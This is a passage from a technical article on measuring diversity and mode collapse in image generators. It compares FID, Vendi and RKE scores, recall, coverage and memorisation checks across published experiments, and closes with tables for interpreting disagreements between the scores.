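With the type-only encoder, B gets a perfect FID and the same Vendi Score as the real data, although it has lost half the variety. Both scores miss the loss because they use the same features. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a generator has preserved variety, and recomputing one score with a different encoder can reveal more than adding another score that uses the same encoder.

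Generator C's Vendi Score is at least as high as the real data's, but its FID is 2.0, the worst possible in this example. Any generator that shares no type with the data gets this FID, even if it repeats a single wrong image. The FID therefore shows that C's images are wrong, but the Vendi Score is needed to tell that they are varied.

### Disagreements on real generators

Latent truncation can make FID and reference-free diversity scores move in opposite directions. BigGAN's RND score and StyleGAN3's Vendi and RKE scores all rose as the range of latent vectors widened. FID improved as the range widened from a very small value and then got worse again in a 2019 experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals, cited by Fowl and colleagues. Chen's test on BigGAN, where FID was best at a setting of 0.8, fits this pattern. Below the best setting for FID, narrowing the range worsens both FID and the diversity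 scores. Above it, widening the range improves the diversity scores but worsens FID, because the extra variety comes with less realistic images.

Scores for models of different designs can disagree in the same way. Friedman and Dieng compared StyleGAN2 with ADM, a 2021 diffusion model, and an autoregressive model, which builds each image piece by piece. All were trained on LSUN photographs of cats or bedrooms. The scores use Inception features. Recall estimates how much of the real data the samples cover.

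| Source of the images | Cats: FID | Cats: recall | Cats: Vendi Score | Bedrooms: FID | Bedrooms: recall | Bedrooms: Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 15.12 | – | – | 8.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 0.43 | 13.55 | 2.35 | 0.48 | 8.76 |
| ADM | 5.57 | 0.52 | 13.09 | 1.90 | 0.51 | 7.97 |
| Autoregressive model | 10.69 | 0.48 | 14.91 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 8.48 |

ADM had the best FID and recall on both datasets but the lowest Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng suggest that it may produce many near-duplicates, but they report no search for duplicates in its output. StyleGAN2's images were less realistic by the paper's precision score, which could also have raised its Vendi Score, because malformed cats can differ from each other in ways that real cats do not. The gap in the Vendi Score is only 3% for cats and 9% for bedrooms, so the case for a real loss of variety is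 stronger for bedrooms.

GigaGAN, a large GAN from 2023, shows why it matters whether diversity is scored within each class or across all classes. Stein and colleagues found that its per-class Vendi Scores on ImageNet were much further below those of real photographs than most diffusion models' scores were, yet its FID was better. The problem does not show in its overall Vendi Score, which was 2,174 in the comparison by Farnia and colleagues, within 5% of the highest among the six models. One would expect this combination from a generator whose classes are distinct from each other but whose images within each class are repetitive.

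The overall Vendi Score can also be high when FID is poor. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored a range of ImageNet generators. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had an overall Vendi Score of 127 and an FID of 22.2 when it generated images of requested classes. EDM-2-XXL, a newer diffusion model, had a lower Vendi Score of 82 but a much better FID of 2.9. EDM-2-XXL also had higher recall, at 0.71 against 0.34.

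Dombrowski and colleagues then ran the same DiT-XL/2 network without class information. Its Vendi Score fell from 127 to 58, but its FID improved to 8.7 and its recall rose to 0.76. Class guidance had probably raised the overall Vendi Score by making the classes more distinct, as in Stein and colleagues' test, so the high score was poor evidence of diversity.

FID and the reference-free scores disagree in a different way on Ospanov and colleagues' coloured elephants. These images resemble generator C's because their variety lies partly outside the reference photographs of ordinary Indian elephants. FID is a sensible measure if the user wants elephants like those in ImageNet. If the user asked for elephants in many colours, the reference set is wrong for the task, and the rise in the Vendi and RKE scores is more relevant.

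FID sometimes conflicts with what people see in the images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared BigGAN with IMM, a newer model that they ran in a single step. IMM's samples looked more diverse in the ImageNet classes they display, but BigGAN had the better FID. A few rows of images can't establish how varied a model is across 1,000 classes, but they show why a reader might want separate scores for fidelity and diversity.

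#### Is the encoder to blame?

Part of the disagreement comes from Inception-V3 rather than from the Fréchet distance. With DINOv2 features, Stein and colleagues found that differences in diversity helped explain the few cases where the distance still disagreed with people's judgements of realism. For example, the distance was worse for DiT-XL/2's strongly guided images, which people found slightly more convincing but varied less within each class. A Fréchet distance on good features can therefore penalise lost diversity.

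But the penalty was small. The strongly guided model had a very good DINOv2 distance despite its large loss of variety within classes, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this distance emphasises fidelity more than diversity. Changing the encoder is worthwhile, but variety within classes still needs to be measured separately.

### Recall and coverage

When real images are available, recall and coverage can help to explain a disagreement. Both depend on nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

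For recall, draw a ball around each *generated* image that just reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of these balls. For coverage, draw a ball around each *real* image that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image. With N real images x₁ to x_N,

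recall = (number of xᵢ inside any generated image's ball)/N

coverage = (number of xᵢ whose own ball contains a generated image)/N

A matching fidelity score, precision, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball.

The difference between recall and coverage matters most when a generator produces a few strange images. Suppose the real images lie at every whole number from 1 to 19 on a line, the generated ones lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 10.5, and k is 1. The stray image at 10.5 is 9 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball stretches from 1.5 to 19.5. Every real image falls inside a ball around a generated image, so recall is 100%. The balls around the real images have a radius of 1, and four of the 19 contain a generated image, so coverage is 21%.

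With the type-and-style encoder, both scores are 0.5 for generators A and B if the samples are large, and 0 for generator C. With the type-only encoder, B's scores rise to 1. The scores therefore reveal C's problem but have the same trouble as FID in separating A from B.

#### Why coverage can stay high

Coverage counts a ball as covered if it contains at least one generated image, so it changes little when a generator makes some types too rarely. If equal numbers of real and generated images come from the same distribution, each neighbour of a real image is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball around a real image contains no generated image only if the k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of 1/2^k. With k = 5, a perfect generator therefore has a coverage of about 0.97.

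Now suppose the generator makes one type at a fraction f of the correct rate but with its full internal variety. The probability that a neighbour is real rises to 1/(1 + f), and coverage of that type becomes

1 − 1/(1 + f)^k

Coverage is still 0.87 at half the correct rate and falls to 0.38 at a tenth. To detect moderately under-produced types, a user should compare their frequencies directly.

Salvy and colleagues modified coverage to reduce this weakness. Their Clipped Coverage counts the generated images in each real ball, up to a maximum of k, and divides by k. It then rescales the average so that a set in which 30% of the images are useless scores about 0.7. This makes the score easier to interpret than ordinary coverage, which at first falls much more slowly as the share of useless images grows.

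Duplicates affect recall and coverage differently. If every generated image has more than k near-identical copies, the balls around the generated images shrink to almost nothing and recall falls towards zero. Extra copies don't change coverage, which then depends on the number of distinct images. Neither score changes much if a single image makes up 5% of an otherwise varied output.

#### Do they work on real images?

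Dombrowski and colleagues tested diversity scores on real ImageNet photographs by removing classes from one of the sets. Recall levelled off at about 0.8 even with all classes present. Coverage followed the number of classes fairly well but was far too high when few classes remained.

The Image Retrieval Score, proposed as an alternative to FID, finds the closest real image to each generated one and counts how many different real images come up. Even a perfect generator would match only about 63% of the training images if it generated as many images as the training set contains, because some would come up several times. The method therefore uses the number of repeated matches to estimate the share that unlimited sampling would reach, much as the birthday paradox test uses duplicates to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. It then divides this estimate by the score for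 held-out real images.

The Image Retrieval Score rose almost in proportion to the number of ImageNet classes. It also distinguished more clearly between models with similar FIDs. The smallest and second-largest versions of EDM-2 had FIDs of 3.79 and 2.92, but Image Retrieval Scores of 0.46 and 0.77. The two measures used different encoders, which may partly explain the difference in sensitivity.

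Vashist and colleagues report two further weaknesses of recall and coverage. In one test, they encoded 5,000 photographs, added noise to the codes and turned them back into images. At the highest noise level, the images were visibly damaged, but recall and coverage were both still 0.99 or higher. The test favours high scores, because each damaged image has its own original in the reference set, but it does show that neither score can replace looking at the images.

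In the other test, the "generated" images were real ImageNet photographs. With k = 1, recall was 0.52 for 10,000 images and 0.50 for 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider it a fault that recall did not rise, since a larger sample leaves fewer gaps. But drawing more images from a generator does not make it more diverse, so a stable score can also be an advantage. Even real images may have a recall of only 0.5, so a real-against-real baseline is essential.

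Their own proposal uses Chamfer distance. It measures coverage as the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, and fidelity as the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one. The coverage distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as the noise increased, and fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the sample of real photographs grew. Because the distance depends on sample size, comparisons need equal numbers of images.

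Vashist and colleagues also constructed two pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. With k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all perfect, although the pentagons share no points. Two sets of points can therefore differ even when several reference-based scores are good.

### Generated images are less varied than real ones

In 2026, Farnia and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of generated and real images on several datasets. With DINOv2 features and a Gaussian kernel, the real images had the highest Vendi and RKE scores on all three datasets below. The table compares the real images with the best model on each score, which was not always the same model.

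| Dataset | Vendi Score: real | Vendi Score: best model | RKE score: real | RKE score: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 | 36.8 | 34.1 |
| FFHQ portraits | 513 | 344 | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 275 | 239 | 11.6 | 10.2 |

The generated images have a lower Vendi Score than the real ones, by 10% for ImageNet, 13% for bedrooms and 33% for portraits. Farnia and colleagues repeated the comparison with CLIP, Inception and DINOv3 features, and the real images always scored at least as high as the generated ones. Friedman and Dieng had already found that none of their image models matched the Vendi Score of its training data.

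The rule has exceptions, such as the strongly guided DiT-XL/2 images that scored higher than real photographs on Inception features. A generated set may therefore score as high as the real data because its classes are more separated or its images are strange, rather than because it has useful variety.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that limited training data contribute to the shortfall, because a finite sample has a lower expected Vendi Score than the full distribution. But a generator that only copied its training images at random would score about as high as the real data, because a sample of 20,000 from ImageNet's 1.2 million images would contain fewer than 200 repeats. The models must therefore be failing to reproduce variety that their training images contain.

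Their experiment with StyleGAN-XL supports this reading. The table adds recall and coverage to the scores for the versions trained on less of ImageNet.

| Training data | Recall | Coverage | RKE score | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.96 | 31.3 | 2,203 |
| Half | 0.59 | 0.94 | 20.8 | 1,432 |
| A tenth | 0.42 | 0.93 | 15.0 | 255 |

The smallest training set had 100,000 images. If a generator output randomly chosen images from it, about 9% of a 20,000-image sample would be repeats. These repeats would lower the Vendi Score by roughly an eighth even if the kernel treated different photographs as completely dissimilar, but the actual score fell by 88%.

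All four scores indicate a loss of diversity, but they differ on its size. Coverage fell by only 3%, so someone relying on it alone would have concluded that the model trained on a tenth of the data was almost as diverse as the one trained on all of it. Coverage can stay high after a model has lost much of its variety because most real photographs can still have at least one generated neighbour. The Vendi Score fell further, but the size of its fall depends on its bandwidth, and nobody has established that the images are 88% less diverse.

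A diffusion model trained on FFHQ gave a similar result. When Farnia and colleagues halved its training data, coverage stayed at 0.74 while recall fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and the Vendi Score from 295 to 261. With a quarter of the data, coverage dropped to 0.52, recall to 0.03 and the Vendi Score to 170.

### The 2025 sanity checks

Räisä and colleagues tested six fidelity scores and six diversity scores (recall, coverage and four variants) on simple artificial distributions where the correct behaviour was known. All twelve scores failed some checks. Of the 14 checks of whether a score measures what it is supposed to, no diversity score passed more than seven, and recall and coverage each passed five.

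The table shows the results most relevant to collapse. Probabilistic recall, the most successful of the six, replaces recall's binary decision with a probability.

| What changes in the generated data | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten types disappear one at a time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same nine types become rarer together | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The number of types grows, first with real types and then with invented ones | Pass | Fail | Pass |
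| One broad type replaces two separate ones | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the last check, which Räisä and colleagues call "mode collapse", the generator fills the gap between two real types with images that belong to neither, rather than repeating itself. All six fidelity scores passed this check because the images in the gap are unrealistic, but all six diversity scores failed it. It is better to treat this as a fidelity problem than as evidence that the diversity scores miss repetition.

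Some checks have no single right answer. If the generated data are much more spread out than the real data, one can argue that the generator's coverage is high, because its outputs span the real data, or low, because few of them resemble typical real data. Räisä and colleagues accepted either answer as long as a score gave it consistently.

The checks use simple artificial distributions, which differ from photographs, and some, such as telling whole numbers from continuous ones, matter more for tables of data than for images. Räisä and colleagues argue that a score with many failures in simple settings is unlikely to do better in complicated ones. This is a reasonable warning, but failing one check does not mean that a score will fail on every image dataset. The researchers recommend using these scores to compare models, not to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms, and preferring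 probabilistic recall when the main concern is that a model leaves out some types of image.

The checks did not include FID, the Vendi Score or RKE, so they provide no evidence that those scores are safer. Salvy and colleagues report that Clipped Coverage does well on the same checks, but they designed the score in response to such problems.

### Copies of the training images

None of the scores discussed so far penalises a generator for copying its training images. Fowl and colleagues argue that memorisation should not earn the highest possible diversity score. A generator that reproduces its training data gets the same reference-free score as the data, so reference-free scores meet this requirement only in the sense that a more varied set could score higher.

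A generator that copies photographs can still get a good FID. In Vashist and colleagues' test with real photographs, FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These values fall almost exactly in proportion to 1/N, so they mostly reflect FID's sample-size error rather than poor coverage. Suppose a generator memorised those 10,000 photographs and produced each one five times. Its 50,000 images would have the same mean and covariance as the 10,000, so its FID would also be about 4.13, which would look like a strong result. The birthday paradox test would easily detect the copying, because a batch of only 118 images would have an even chance of containing a duplicate.

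A generator that had memorised a million photographs would be much harder to detect without the training data. Stein and colleagues tested three automatic memorisation scores and found none of them reliable. Two gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training images with test images that the models could not have memorised, so those two scores were mainly measuring something other than memorisation.

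Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copies of training images instead. For each generated image, the search compares the pixel distance to the closest training image with the distances to other close training images, and a person tunes the threshold. The search found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models. It gave no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN bedrooms, although some models reproduced the content of training images with different pixels.

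### Matching failures to scores

The next table shows how the main scores respond to six failures. It assumes a suitable encoder and bandwidth, equal sample sizes and a baseline for the diversity score.

| Failure | FID | Vendi and RKE scores | Recall and coverage | More direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped types | Usually rises, but little for rare or average-looking types | Usually fall, but little for rare types | Usually fall | Compare class or cluster counts with the real data |
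| Low variation within types | May hardly change | Fall within each type; the overall score may rise | Often fall, coverage slowly | Score each type separately |
| Duplicates | May hardly change | Fall if the kernel separates unrelated images | Respond to widespread copying, not to one repeated image | Birthday paradox test |
| Noise or malformed images | Usually rises | May rise | May stay high | Look at the images |
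| Wrong types | Rises | May be high | Fall if wrong types replace real ones | Precision, then look at images far from any real one |
| Memorised training images | Can be very low | Match the score of the copied images | Can be high | Search the training set |

Researchers should therefore look at the images before reporting a rise in the Vendi Score as an improvement. Friedman and Dieng themselves warn that random noise can score high and recommend also using a quality score.

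Reading FID and a diversity score together requires deciding what counts as high and low for each. FID can be compared with that of a similar model on the same dataset. The diversity score is best compared with that of an equally large set of real images. The table uses per-type diversity scores where types are available.

| FID | Diversity score | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
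| Low | Close to real images | Neither score has found a fault | Try another encoder and search for copied training images |
| Low | Clearly below real images | Realistic images may be hiding a loss of variety | Look for duplicates and list the lowest-scoring types |
| High | Close to or above real images | The images may be wrong, malformed or varied in ways the reference lacks | Look at the images and check that the reference suits the task |
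| High | Clearly below real images | Collapse is likely, perhaps with poor image quality as well | Count types, then look for repeated images within them |

Moderate truncation can improve FID while reducing variety, which gives the pattern in the second row. Sampling latent vectors from a wider range may then recover some of the variety. If the pattern appears without truncation, the generator is the more likely cause.
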